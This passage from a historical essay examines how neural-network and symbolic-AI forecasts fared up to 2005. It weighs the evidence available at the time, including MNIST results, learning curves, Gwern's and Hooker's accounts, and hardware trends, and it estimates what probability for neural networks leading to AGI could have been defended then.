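Backpropagation set off a boom. Olazaran cites one estimate that the number of neural-network researchers rose from 200 to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988, and another that about 300 companies were selling the technology by the end of 1990. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, commissioned a five-month review, which appeared as MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989).

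Jasper Lupo, the DARPA manager who sponsored the review, wrote in its foreword that neural networks "will provide the next major advance in computing technology". He reportedly told a conference in 1988 that they were more important than the atom bomb. Bernard Widrow, the Stanford engineer who directed the review, complained in the same volume that hype "casts a dark shadow" over the field. The physicist Richard Feynman asked the reviewers what neural networks were good for, how they knew, and what other techniques could do the same job.

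The reviewers' conclusions were more guarded than Lupo's foreword. They wrote that neural networks, if they realised their full potential, could be used for vision, speech and robotics without specially written software. They did give a timeframe for hardware, and expected machines within five or six years that could hold about 10¹⁰ connections and process 10¹² of them a second.

DARPA's managers were also cautious. They had a proposal for an eight-year, $390 million programme, but approved a $33 million trial. Olazaran says the trial was to last 28 months, but the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) gives 17. According to The Scientist's *Funding Briefs*, much of the money was for comparing neural networks with Bayesian classifiers, a rival statistical method, on speed, accuracy and cost. Craig Fields, the agency's deputy director for research, called the programme a gamble. He said people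 believed that large networks would do well on large problems, but that the theory was "not good enough to support that statement".

In the magazine column *AI: great expectations*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (1988) wrote sceptically that neural networks were the new fashion after the disappointments of factory robots and expert systems (programs built from specialists' rules). He warned that neural networks had been in fashion before. In 1962, he wrote, a distinguished Stanford professor had predicted that programming would be obsolete by 1963 because people would simply talk to neural networks in English.

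The professor was Widrow, and he doesn't seem to have said that. When Brooks reposted the column in 2025, he looked up the 1962 paper. In it, Widrow described a machine with 102 adjustable connections and planned one with 1,500 within a year. He wrote that people would teach such a machine "with the language of men, not with machine language", which Brooks had apparently taken to mean conversation in English. Brooks admitted that he had exaggerated Widrow's own exaggeration. Retelling can inflate failed forecasts as well as successful ones, and a reader who trusted the column in 2005 would have counted a failed prediction that Widrow never made.

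### De Garis's billion neurons

Hugo de Garis made the clearest dated forecast of the 1990s. He led the Brain Builder Group at the ATR research laboratory in Kyoto, and promised an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001. His group planned to use a program to evolve small networks by variation and selection, then join them into a brain. In *A 50,000 Neuron Artificial Brain*, the group called the target "quite feasible because RAM is cheap".

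Members of the Extropians, a futurist mailing list, were following de Garis's progress. In *de Garis brain project*, Broderick (1996) quoted de Garis's claim on his website that he already had 10 million neurons and expected to reach his target on time. Thirteen months later, Broderick (1997) reported in *the latest on de Garis's CAM brains* that the website still gave the same figure and still described the project as on time. Readers could not tell whether the page was out of date or the project had stalled.

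In February 2001, *An artificial brain* (de Garis and Korkin, 2001) described a brain of 75 million neurons that would control a robot kitten. This was 7.5% of the billion neurons de Garis had promised by that year. According to a 2002 post, *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*, he later blamed the end of the project on the bankruptcy of Starlab, the Brussels company he had joined in 2000. The bankruptcy may explain why he stopped, but not why he was so far short of his target in 2001.

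Even if de Garis had built the billion neurons he promised, this would have shown little about AGI, because nobody knew what that many neurons, evolved and wired together in this way, could do.

### Claims to know how the brain learns

Some researchers expected neural networks to succeed because they thought they were close to understanding the brain. Rosenblatt wrote in 1958 that the ancient problem of how people perceive and remember was "about to yield". He proposed that a cell grows stronger whenever it is active. He admitted that nobody had found this in real neurons, but said this was not surprising because the change would be so hard to detect. That may have been true, but it also meant that failing to find the effect could not count against his proposal.

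The biologist Gerald Edelman proposed in the 1980s that groups of neurons compete and that experience selects the winners, and he presented the idea to the DARPA reviewers in 1988. Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld-computer company Palm, argued in his 2004 book *On Intelligence* that the cortex works by storing sequences and predicting what comes next. In 2005 he started a company to build machines on that principle. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, who made backpropagation popular, were more cautious. They wrote in 1986 that the method, as it stood, was not a plausible model of learning in brains.

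These theories differ too much to all be complete explanations, and neuroscientists had not accepted any of them as one by 2005. That was a good reason to discount the next announcement. It counted most against forecasts that depended on a discovery in neuroscience, such as Bostrom's guess of 2012, and much less against engineers who were content with any method that worked. A handful of famous theories also doesn't give a failure rate, because nobody has counted the modest proposals that turned out to be partly right.

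The best-known failure of this kind was a prediction by the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who told a TED audience in 2009 that his team could build a human brain in ten years. The team did not, but nobody in 2005 could have used that failure as a reason for doubt.

### The rivals' forecasts

Predictions for symbolic AI had a similar record. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of its founders, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, 29 years after the deadline. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

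*Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, so the report warrants the same caution as press reports about Rosenblatt.

Governments believed such forecasts too. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build parallel computers that would reason by logic and converse in ordinary language. It ended in 1992 after spending about $400 million. The engineers had built parallel computers, but none that could hold a conversation. The Pentagon responded to the Japanese plan with its Strategic Computing programme, which funded expert systems among other things. According to War on the Rocks, a defence website, that programme cost more than $1 billion and faded away in the early 1990s after promising too much.

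Cyc, the project to encode common sense by hand, never had a moment of obvious failure. Its founder, Douglas Lenat, estimated in 1986 that it would take about 350 person-years. By 2005 his team had put in far more than that and was still entering facts.

| Forecast | Route | Deadline | Position at the end of 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy, 1958: a perceptron that reads and writes | Neural networks | About 1959 | Missed |
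| Rosenblatt, 1958: perceptrons that recognise people and obey speech | Neural networks | None | Partly achieved, by other methods |
| MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 1988: hardware for 10¹² connections a second | Neural networks | 1993–94 | Not in common use |
| De Garis, 1996: a billion artificial neurons | Evolved neural networks | 2001 | Missed |
| Simon and Newell, 1958: a computer as chess champion | Symbolic AI | 1968 | Achieved in 1997 |
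| Simon, 1965: machines that can do any human work | Symbolic AI | 1985 | Missed |
| Fifth Generation, 1982: computers that converse | Symbolic AI | 1992 | Missed |
| Lenat, 1986: Cyc finished | Symbolic AI | 350 person-years | Unfinished |

### Was this a reason to doubt neural networks in particular?

The record of failed predictions was mostly a reason to doubt anyone who gave an early date. If confident forecasts fail for every route to AGI, another failure is strong evidence that confident forecasters are unreliable, but it doesn't help much in judging which route is best.

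Suppose, with invented numbers, that somebody gives neural networks and symbolic AI each a 20% chance of being the route to AGI, and gives everything else, including methods nobody has invented yet, 60%. Suppose also that a route that will eventually work has a 60% chance of disappointing people for its first few decades, while a dead end is certain to. After both have disappointed, each falls to about 14%, and everything else rises to about 71%. The record therefore gave some support to people like Yudkowsky, who rejected both and expected a design that nobody had yet produced, but none to those who used the failures of neural networks as an argument for symbolic AI.

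By this standard, Yudkowsky was partly fair when he mocked neural networks in 2007 for not producing general intelligence in three decades. He was right that they hadn't, and he was at least as hard on symbolic AI. But neural networks look like a much less stale idea given that symbolic AI, their main rival, hadn't produced it in fifty years.

An approach's failure is also weaker evidence against it if few people were trying it. The trade paper *EE Times* reported in 1988 that DARPA had spent $500 million on artificial intelligence over the previous ten years, about fifteen times what it then approved for neural networks. The reviewers found that most neural-network applications still ran on cheap personal computers because nobody had funded the work. Sponsors may have had good reasons to stay away, but by 2005 researchers had tested symbolic AI with far more money, so its failures should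 have counted more heavily against it.

Selective recall also distorts the table, which contains only famous forecasts. Forecasts often become famous because they are extravagant. The Navy's prediction of a conscious machine is well remembered, but few people remember the engineers who promised a network that would read handwritten postcodes and then built one.

### "Once computers are large enough"

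Supporters of neural networks could answer that the method was sound and would work once computers were large enough. This forecast had no deadline, so it could be proved wrong only if computers became large enough and the method still didn't work.

The claim that a neural network will succeed once it is large enough can be a good hypothesis if its supporters say how large. Suppose someone had predicted in 1990 that a network would transcribe ordinary conversation once researchers could afford 1,000 times as much computing. If computing power per dollar doubles every eighteen months, they could afford it after ten doublings, in 2005. If the network still couldn't do the job then, the forecast would have failed. It also helps to predict intermediate results. If size is what matters, a network ten times as large should already do noticeably better, and researchers can test that without waiting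 fifteen years.

Saying that a network failed because the computer was too small becomes an excuse if the only sign of a large enough computer is that the network works, since every failure can then be explained the same way. Lenat could have defended Cyc similarly, by saying that it would work once it contained enough facts. But the connectionists' condition was likely to be met sooner or later, because chipmakers were going to make computers cheaper whatever happened in AI, whereas Cyc got more facts only if somebody paid people to enter them.

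Rosenblatt himself described training a perceptron with several layers as a problem that needed theory. A larger computer would not have supplied that theory, so it is wrong to say that the perceptron lacked only computing power.

The hardware explanation works better for the boom of the 1980s. MIT Lincoln Laboratory said at the time that hardware was holding applications back, and warned that without better machines the field would "once again drift off into the wilderness". The ImageNet winners of 2012 trained their network on two graphics cards that could together do at most roughly 1.6 × 10¹² multiplications and additions a second, close to the speed the laboratory's reviewers had expected by 1994. The comparison is loose, because the reviewers had special-purpose chips in mind, but it suggests that their main mistake was about when ordinary researchers would get the hardware. Nobody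 could have known this in 2005, but people could have known that the required hardware had not yet arrived and so the hypothesis was still untested.

Others have made the hardware argument only in retrospect. A commenter on *the perceptron controversy*, a forum post about this history, argues that neural networks could not have succeeded twenty years earlier because the silicon they needed would have been unaffordable. That may well be true, but the early enthusiasts deserve credit for the argument only if they made it themselves.

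The journalist Robert Wright interviewed Hinton in 1983, when Hinton was arguing for large networks of simple units working in parallel. In *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, Wright (2026) says that the power of today's language models was implicit in that approach "only in a vague way", and doubts that even Hinton saw the whole picture. Wright himself had assumed that people would have to build the meanings of words into the machine. Hinton made an excellent research bet, but it was barely a forecast because it specified no size or date.

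A sceptic in 2005 could fairly have asked connectionists how much computing power they needed and what they expected it to do. Moravec had published a figure for the computing power, but he wanted to run something other than neural networks on it.

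## What did the evidence about rival approaches look like in 2005?

Connectionists in 2005 could not say how much computing power AGI would need, but they and their rivals had published results on smaller problems. A person could reasonably have known about those results at the end of that year. Neural networks had done very well at a few narrow tasks, but most machine learning researchers preferred other methods, which often did about as well with less trouble.

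### What neural networks had achieved

The oldest argument for neural networks was that the brain is a network of cells that learns, so some network that learns can be intelligent. But artificial networks copied the brain only loosely, and the argument supports whole brain emulation at least as well, so nobody could use it to predict which route would work first.

The best practical success was in reading handwriting. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) compared many methods on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. The paper's convolutional network, LeNet-5, applied the same small feature detectors at every position in the image, so it could recognise a stroke wherever it appeared, which Rosenblatt's perceptron could not do. LeNet-5 got 0.95% of the test digits wrong, compared with 5.0%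 for a program that looked for the most similar stored images. NCR sold a cheque reader built around LeNet-5, which read millions of cheques a month according to the paper's introduction and several million a day according to its abstract.

At IBM, Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon learned backgammon by playing against itself. Its neural network estimated who was winning, and after each move it shifted its previous estimate towards the new one. An early version trained for 300,000 games and then lost 13 points over 51 games against top human players. A mid-1990s version trained for 1.5 million games and lost one point over 40 games. It also looked further ahead, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement. Researchers who tried the same method on chess and Go had much less success, perhaps because the dice in backgammon force a program to explore positions it would otherwise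 avoid.

Schmidhuber and his student Sepp Hochreiter showed in 1997 that their LSTM network could connect events more than 1,000 steps apart, though only in artificial tests. By 2005 Schmidhuber's group was applying it to recorded speech.

The result closest to today's language models was modest. In 2003 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in Montreal trained a neural network to predict the next word of a text. It learned a list of numbers for each word, which let it apply what it learned about one word to similar ones. They measured its performance by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words that would be as hard to predict among, so lower is better. On about a million words of text, the network reached 252 and the best conventional model 312. On 14 million words of news the gap was much smaller, 109 against 117, and training took three weeks on 40 processors. The two collections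 were too different for a clean comparison, but a reader in 2005 could easily have concluded that the network's advantage would disappear as the data grew.

### What counted against them

Networks with many layers were hard to train. In backpropagation, the error signal passes back through the network, and each layer multiplies it by some number. The most common type of unit contributed a factor of at most 0.25. With connection strengths of around one, ten such layers shrink the signal to less than a millionth of its size (0.25¹⁰), so the layers nearest the input learn almost nothing. Hochreiter had analysed this "vanishing gradient" in 1991. LSTM solved the problem for sequences, and convolutional networks partly avoided it, but nobody had a general solution.

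Neural networks also had a rival with much better theory behind it. A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes of examples by the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Finding that boundary is a convex problem, which means that any solution that small changes can't improve is the best one overall. A neural network's training can in principle get stuck at a worse solution. LeCun and colleagues reported that this hardly ever mattered in practice, but they called the reason "somewhat of a theoretical mystery".

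Five years later, Simard, Steinkraus and Platt returned to MNIST in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003). They made extra training images by distorting the originals, either with simple shifts and slants or with "elastic" distortions that imitate the unsteadiness of a writer's hand. The table combines their results with older ones.

| Method | Extra training images | Test error | Year |
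|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest stored images | None | 5.0% | 1998 |
| Plain network, 300 hidden units | None | 4.7% | 1998 |
| LeNet-5 | None | 0.95% | 1998 |
| LeNet-5 | Simple distortions | 0.8% | 1998 |
| Three LeNet-4 networks combined | Simple distortions | 0.7% | 1998 |
| SVM adapted to images | Simple distortions | 0.6% | 2002 |
| Plain network, 800 hidden units | None | 1.6% | 2003 |
| Plain network, 800 hidden units | Elastic distortions | 0.7% | 2003 |
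| Convolutional network | Simple distortions | 0.6% | 2003 |
| Convolutional network | Elastic distortions | 0.4% | 2003 |

Neural networks held the record at the end of 2003, but they made only 20 fewer errors than the SVM in 10,000 digits (40 against 60), and they had been trained on a kind of image that the SVM hadn't been given. When both were trained with simple distortions, they tied. So on the benchmark most favourable to them, neural networks were level with a method that was easier to use and came with a guarantee.

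Elsewhere, the most famous successes came from other methods. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov by examining up to 200 million chess positions a second and judging them by rules that its engineers had largely written and tuned themselves. In 2005 Google won a US government evaluation of Arabic and Chinese translation by using statistics about short phrases, collected from enormous amounts of text.

In October 2005 a Volkswagen called Stanley, built by a Stanford team under Sebastian Thrun, won DARPA's Grand Challenge by driving itself 132 miles through the Mojave Desert in just under seven hours. The year before, no entrant had managed eight miles. Stanley's software treated its laser readings as uncertain and calculated the probability that the ground ahead was safe. As the car drove, the software also learned the colour of ground that the lasers had measured as smooth, and used it to identify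 smooth ground further ahead. This learning used simple statistical models instead of a neural network.

Anyone who followed these results could see that data and calculation were displacing hand-written knowledge, but it was much harder to foresee that neural networks would benefit most.

### What researchers believed

At first glance, publication data suggest that connectionism had already won by 2005. In *Neurons Spike Back*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) searched a large database of scientific papers for connectionist terms such as "perceptron" and "deep learning" and symbolic terms such as "expert system" and "Lisp". They found 106,278 connectionist papers and 65,522 symbolic ones. By their measure of academic influence, symbolic AI led from the early 1960s and connectionism moved clearly ahead in the mid-1990s.

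The data are good evidence only that symbolic AI was in decline, not that most experts in 2005 expected neural networks to win. The comparison leaves out SVMs and most Bayesian methods, which by then were the rivals to neural networks. Engineers with no interest in general intelligence also routinely used artificial neural networks as a tool. And Cardon and colleagues collected their data in 2018, after the deep learning boom had greatly increased the number of connectionist papers, so connectionism's later success may make its earlier influence look larger than it was.

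Within machine learning, the picture was nearly the reverse. Simard and colleagues wrote in 2003 that neural networks had "fallen out of favor" over the previous five years. In 2000 the organisers of Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS), a leading machine learning conference, reported that submissions with "neural networks" in the title were less likely than others to be accepted. Submissions with SVMs or Bayesian networks in the title did better. This is only a correlation, and the neural-network papers may have been weaker. But Simard and colleagues were writing at the time, and were themselves using neural networks successfully.

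Later recollections are more dramatic. A computer vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues in 2018 that nobody working on neural networks could publish a paper until about 2010, and that people in his laboratory had to make an effort to eat lunch with LeCun when he visited. The claim about publishing can't be literally true, since Bengio's language model and the MNIST record both appeared in 2003. Cardon and colleagues give a more moderate account, in which institutional support was very rare between 1995 and 2007 and conferences turned papers down. The small group around Hinton, LeCun and Bengio depended on the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research.

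Even close colleagues disagreed about neural networks. In March 1995 Vladimir Vapnik, who had helped invent the SVM, bet his manager at Bell Labs, Larry Jackel, a dinner that by March 2005 nobody in their right mind would still be using neural networks like those of 1995. Jackel bet another dinner that by 2000 people would understand why large neural networks worked so well. Both lost, because in 2005 neural networks were still in use and nobody could properly explain them.

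An outsider who deferred to expert opinion in 2005 would therefore have doubted both symbolic AI and neural networks, as Yudkowsky did. But specialists complained about convexity and the "black magic" of training, while Yudkowsky thought no generic learner could be enough.

### Gwern's trap

Expert opinion is less useful if something prevents the experts from seeing the relevant evidence, and Gwern thinks this happened with neural networks. He drafted *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise* for his 2019 newsletter, after years of watching the networks improve. In it he asks why he and nearly everyone else had ignored connectionism, and whether they were "wrong, or just unlucky". He could not remember any graph of its progress, so he also asks "what graph should I have believed, or if it didn't exist, why not?"

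When a researcher has little data and computing power, the easiest way to improve a program is to build in what people already know about the problem. A specialised program with built-in knowledge then beats a general learner that has to discover everything from examples. The general learner might win with a thousand times the resources, but nobody can run that test yet.

When a general method loses the comparisons that people can run, it also loses funding and talent. It needs both, because it takes a lot of trial and error to make a general method work well. With the right techniques, researchers could have built impressive prototypes on the supercomputers of the time, and the prototypes would have justified the cost. But finding those techniques would have taken many failed attempts on the same supercomputers, and nobody would pay for those attempts without first seeing a prototype.

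Meanwhile, computers keep getting cheaper. This changes little at first, because people aren't persuaded by the claim that a method that has kept failing will work on future machines. Eventually hardware becomes so cheap that a few people with almost no funding can pay for all the failed experiments themselves. They find the techniques and beat the specialised programs, and their success looks sudden.

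The MNIST results fit the beginning of this argument fairly well. Gwern says general methods will perform worst at an early stage. Neural networks did not perform worst on MNIST, but LeNet-5 wasn't very general, because its designers had built in the knowledge that a shape stays the same when it moves. The plain network of 1998, which had no built-in knowledge of images, did hardly better than looking up similar digits. By 2003 a plain network with more training images matched the best convolutional result of 1998. But the extra images also supplied knowledge about handwriting, so the improvement did not come from general learning alone.

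If Gwern is right, the poor results of general methods before 2005 were weak evidence against them, because on the small computers of the time, a method that was going to succeed would have looked almost as bad as one that wasn't. That partly excuses people who saw no sign of deep learning's success, but not those who treated the poor results as strong evidence that the methods would fail, since they could have worked out the effect of small computers.

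The argument doesn't show which approach would succeed either. Genetic algorithms are also general and also improve with more computing power, so in 2005 the same excuse applied to them. Gwern was also explaining a success he already knew about. By the time he wrote *2019 News*, he thought it looked more likely every year that a very large number of simple units, trained for long enough, would lead to AGI. Someone who reasoned about the trap in 2005 should have become less confident that neural networks would fail, without becoming confident that they would succeed.

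### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google Brain, offers a related explanation that gives chance a larger part. She says an idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Hooker's main example is the "lost decades" of neural networks. Most of the necessary algorithms existed by 1989, but training a network is mostly multiplying big tables of numbers. An ordinary processor does this slowly because it handles one instruction at a time and fetches its data through a single narrow channel. Graphics chips do it much faster because they work in parallel. Hooker notes that in 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four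 graphics chips.

Symbolic AI had better luck with software tools. Its researchers could use Lisp and Prolog, programming languages well suited to logic, while connectionists had to write much of their own software until tools such as Torch appeared in 2002. So the long dominance of symbolic AI was weaker evidence of its merit than it seemed.

In the 1990s, LeCun and colleagues trained a network with multiple layers that was small enough for the machines they had. Hooker goes too far when she writes that ordinary processors made it impossible to train multilayer networks, because they limited a network's size much more than its depth.

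Hooker and Gwern disagree about whether deep learning could have arrived much earlier. If hardware was decisive, as Hooker argues, a different chip in 1990 might have brought it forward by many years. Gwern thinks the delay was unavoidable, and that even inventing backpropagation in the 1950s would have made little difference. In the forum post *nature of progress in deep learning*, Andrej likewise found it hard to name any single thing that would have produced AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, ten years earlier. Gwern seems closer to the truth about 1990, because even with a perfect chip, researchers would have had no web full of photographs to train a network on. Hooker has a better case about the years just before 2012, when researchers depended on cheap chips from the video game market.

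By Hooker's account, the doubters were unlucky in one respect, because few people outside the chip industry would have thought games were relevant to AGI. But she cites papers from 2004 and 2005 in which researchers ran neural networks on graphics chips. A specialist could have known about these papers at the end of 2005, although it would be harsh to expect this of a philosopher.

### Graphs that anyone could have drawn

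Gwern couldn't remember a performance graph for connectionism, but researchers had published enough data to draw several. LeCun and colleagues tested three sizes of convolutional network on MNIST. The error rate fell from 1.7% for LeNet-1, which had about 2,600 adjustable values, to 1.1% for LeNet-4, which had 17,000, and 0.95% for LeNet-5, which had 60,000. They also trained LeNet-5 on 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 digits, and concluded that more data would improve it further.

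These graphs have only three points each, and size didn't always help much. When LeCun and colleagues increased a plain network from 300 hidden units to 1,000, its error fell only from 4.7% to 4.5%. The networks also differed in design, and the smallest one was given coarser images. A sceptic could reasonably have attributed the good results to clever design rather than size.

The same paper gives a formula that explains why size and data should go together. A learner usually does worse on new examples than on those it trained on, and the gap between the two error rates is roughly

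gap = k × (h / P)^α

where P is the number of training examples, h measures how complicated a pattern the learner can fit, k is a constant, and α lies between 0.5 and 1. A more flexible learner makes fewer errors in training but has a wider gap. More examples narrow the gap. If α is 0.5, four times as many examples halve it, or allow a learner four times as flexible with no increase in the gap. The best learner for a small collection is therefore a fairly rigid one, and the best for a huge collection is more flexible. Anyone who put this together with the growth of the web had a reason to expect that flexible learners would gain on rigid ones. But SVMs can be made flexible too, so the formula didn't favour neural networks over every rival.

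*Learning Curves* (Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, 1993), a paper from Bell Labs, proposed a method for making such forecasts. The method predicted how well a program would do on a large dataset without training it on all the data, so that resources could go to the most promising candidates. That is close to what the under-resourced connectionists in Gwern's account needed.

The clearest graph came from research on language. In *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, Banko and Brill (2001) tested five learning programs on choosing between commonly confused words, such as "then" and "than". Earlier studies had used at most a million words of training text, and on an ordinary graph accuracy seemed to be levelling off at that point. Banko and Brill used up to a billion words and plotted accuracy against the logarithm of the amount of text. The lines kept rising almost straight, so accuracy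 improved by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in text. With about 20 million words, the program that had been worst at a million beat the best result any other program had achieved at a million. A very simple program that was among the best at a million words was the worst at a billion.

Banko and Brill, two Microsoft researchers, concluded that there was no reason to trust a ranking of methods made on a million words once people had much more data. They published this conclusion, with a graph to support it, 18 years before Gwern made it the main point of an argument. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, makes the general point that no single score can show whether one method will overtake another as the data grow. It also describes cases where performance gets worse with more data, so extrapolating from a learning curve is never entirely safe.

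The graph was not evidence for deep learning. *The Scaling Hypothesis* cites it among cases in which the curves cross and "the neural method eventually wins", but Banko and Brill tested no multilayer networks. They included a single-layer perceptron but deliberately didn't identify its line. Gwern seems to have interpreted the graph in light of what was learned later. A reply from 2002, *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates*, disagreed, reporting that even a billion words were not enough to settle how common some words are.

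Computers were also getting faster. Simard and colleagues thought theirs were 1.5 orders of magnitude, or about 32 times, faster than those LeCun's group had used eight years before. That implies speed doubled about every nineteen months.

A diligent reader in 2005 could have graphed falling error on handwritten digits, rising accuracy on confusable words, and falling computing costs. Together, these trends were good evidence that learning programs would keep improving as data and computing power grew, and that rankings from small experiments might not last. But no graph connected these trends to general intelligence. Extending the line for digits, for example, would only have predicted a program that reads digits perfectly.

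### What people learned after 2005

Much of the evidence that now seems decisive came after 2005, so the date of a text matters when judging it. When Yudkowsky made fun of neural networks in 2007 and 2008, he could have known about the 2006 results but not those of 2009 or 2012.

In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published a way to train a deep network one layer at a time, which avoided the worst of the vanishing gradient problem. On MNIST, with no built-in knowledge about images, the network had an error rate of 1.25%, against 1.4% for an SVM. The lead was small, but the result showed that deep networks could be trained, and Hinton began to promote the name "deep learning". Most of the field was still unconvinced. According to Cardon and colleagues, when NIPS turned down the group's papers in 2007, the group held its own meeting at a nearby hotel.

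Two obstacles to training neural networks, slow computers and small datasets, began to ease in 2009. Rajat Raina and colleagues at Stanford showed that graphics chips could train some networks up to 70 times faster. The same year, Fei-Fei Li's group introduced ImageNet, which grew to 14 million labelled photographs, whereas LeCun's group had used a collection of 9,298 digits for its 1989 postcode reader. In 2010 Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Schmidhuber's institute used a graphics chip to train a large plain network on distorted digits, and reduced the MNIST error to 0.35%. They needed no new algorithm, which is good evidence that network size and computing speed had been the obstacle on that task.

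Most of AlexNet's design was in print by the end of 2005, seven years before it won in October 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the next best team. A researcher interviewed by Cardon and colleagues recalled that Li asked LeCun whether the winning network was really so different from the ones he had invented in the 1980s, and that LeCun said they were exactly the same. He was exaggerating, because AlexNet used a new trick to stop the network from memorising its examples and a type of unit that weakens the error signal much less than the units in his early networks did.

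## What probability for neural networks could have been defended in 2005?

Yudkowsky never gave a probability that neural networks would lead to AGI, and Bostrom, Moravec and Legg forecast dates for AGI without giving a probability for the route. A critic who thinks any of them was badly wrong therefore has to estimate the probability that a careful person could have given at the end of 2005. The evidence supports only a wide range, from about one in eight to nearly one in two. The wording of the question and the list of rival routes affect the answer about as much as the evidence does.

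### Fixing the claim

"Neural networks will lead to AGI" can mean at least three things:

- Gradient-trained neural networks will be the main component of the first AGI.
- Some brain-inspired method will be the main component.
- Some form of machine learning will be the main component.

"Gradient-trained" means trained by backpropagation or something like it. If such networks lead to AGI, then machine learning has led to AGI, so nobody can consistently give the claim about gradient-trained networks a higher probability than the claim about machine learning. Brain-inspired methods and machine learning only partly overlap, since whole brain emulation copies a brain without training anything and a support vector machine (SVM) learns without imitating a brain.

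The table shows how one person's beliefs lead to three different answers. The shares are invented.

| Route to the first AGI | Share | Gradient-trained network | Brain-inspired | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-trained neural networks | 20% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Networks that use the brain's own learning rules | 10% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whole brain emulation | 10% | No | Yes | No |
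| Other learning methods, such as Bayesian or evolutionary ones | 20% | No | No | Yes |
| Symbolic AI and other hand-designed programs | 20% | No | No | No |
| Something outside all these families | 20% | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| Total | 100% | 20% | At least 40% | At least 50% |

If half of the methods in the last row turned out to learn from data, the figure for machine learning would rise to 60%. Someone who said 60% in 2005 and someone who said 20% might therefore have held the same views but answered different questions.

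"Brain-inspired" is the vaguest of these terms. The table counts gradient-trained networks as brain-inspired because they consist of simple connected units. But backpropagation was never a convincing account of how brains learn, and a stricter definition would exclude them, which would cut the 40% to 20%. Bostrom's 1998 forecast looks right only if these networks count as brain-inspired.

Forecasts still depend on how the claim is worded. Barnett's *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, is almost the same as the first claim above. In a copy of the page from about October 2024, the median answer of 267 forecasters was 95%, and the mean was 84.8%. A few months later, most of the AI researchers surveyed by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence doubted that large language models would lead to AGI, according to RTInsights'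 *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI*. The two results are compatible because a language model is only one kind of neural network.

The estimate below is the probability that the claim about gradient-trained networks is true, given that somebody eventually builds an AGI. A network counts as the main component if the system would lose most of its general ability without it. A symbolic reasoner that used a network only to read images would not qualify.

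### An estimate from six routes

Suppose a careful forecaster at the end of 2005 lists six routes to AGI: symbolic AI, gradient-trained neural networks, Bayesian networks, genetic algorithms, whole brain emulation, and a designed architecture of many specialised parts. Before looking at any evidence, she gives each the same probability, so neural networks start at one in six, or odds of 1 to 5.

She then multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio for each body of evidence. Both ratios here are illustrations, since nobody can measure them.

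The first piece of evidence is the brain, the only general intelligence anyone has examined, which is a network of cells that learns by changing its connections. A forecaster in 2005 might judge this fact two to four times as likely if trained networks were going to lead to AGI as it would be if another approach were. She couldn't defend a much higher ratio, because the brain is also evidence for copying it directly, and because it doesn't seem to use backpropagation.

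She might then multiply her odds by anything from one third to 1 to account for the weak results and failed predictions. A factor of 1 means she learns nothing from them, since the rivals had disappointed people too and any general learner would have looked weak on small computers. A factor of one third means she thinks such a poor record was three times as likely if neural networks were not going to win.

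The lowest combination is

1/5 × 2 × 1/3 = 2/15

Odds of 2 to 15 are a probability of about 12%. The highest combination is

1/5 × 4 × 1 = 4/5

and odds of 4 to 5 are about 44%. If she takes 3 for the brain and one half for the record, she gets odds of 3 to 10, or 23%.

In 2005, two people could have reasoned carefully from the same facts and reached different estimates of the chance that neural networks would be the route to AGI, such as 15% and 40%. Even the person who said 40% would have thought it somewhat more likely that the route would be something else.

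### Why the list of routes matters so much

The forecaster could have sorted the same six routes into three broader ones: minds that programmers design, networks that learn, and minds copied from nature, by scanning a brain or imitating evolution. Neural networks would then start with one chance in three, or odds of 1 to 2, and the same two factors would give a range of 25% to 67%. The regrouping multiplies her odds by 2.5 even though she has learned nothing new about AI. That is a bigger change than raising the factor for the brain from 2 to 4.

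| Equal shares among | Before the evidence | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 routes | 33% | 25% | 43% | 67% |
| 6 routes | 17% | 12% | 23% | 44% |
| 8 routes | 13% | 9% | 18% | 36% |

Writers of the period divided the field differently. The contents page of Kurzweil's 2005 book, *When Humans Transcend Biology*, lists a different six tools of AI, which include expert systems, Markov models and recursive search but not brain emulation. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the introduction to a collection by AGI researchers, Pennachin and Goertzel sort the field into eight approaches, one of them based on neural networks. They admit that some chapters don't fit any of these, including Yudkowsky's, which they describe as "integrative in a sense" although it doesn't combine existing AI algorithms.

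Psychologists call this sensitivity to the list "partition dependence". *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, a 2005 paper by Craig Fox and Robert Clemen, reports that people's probabilities lean towards an equal share for each event the questioner lists. Fox and Clemen suggest that people begin with equal shares and adjust too little for what they know.

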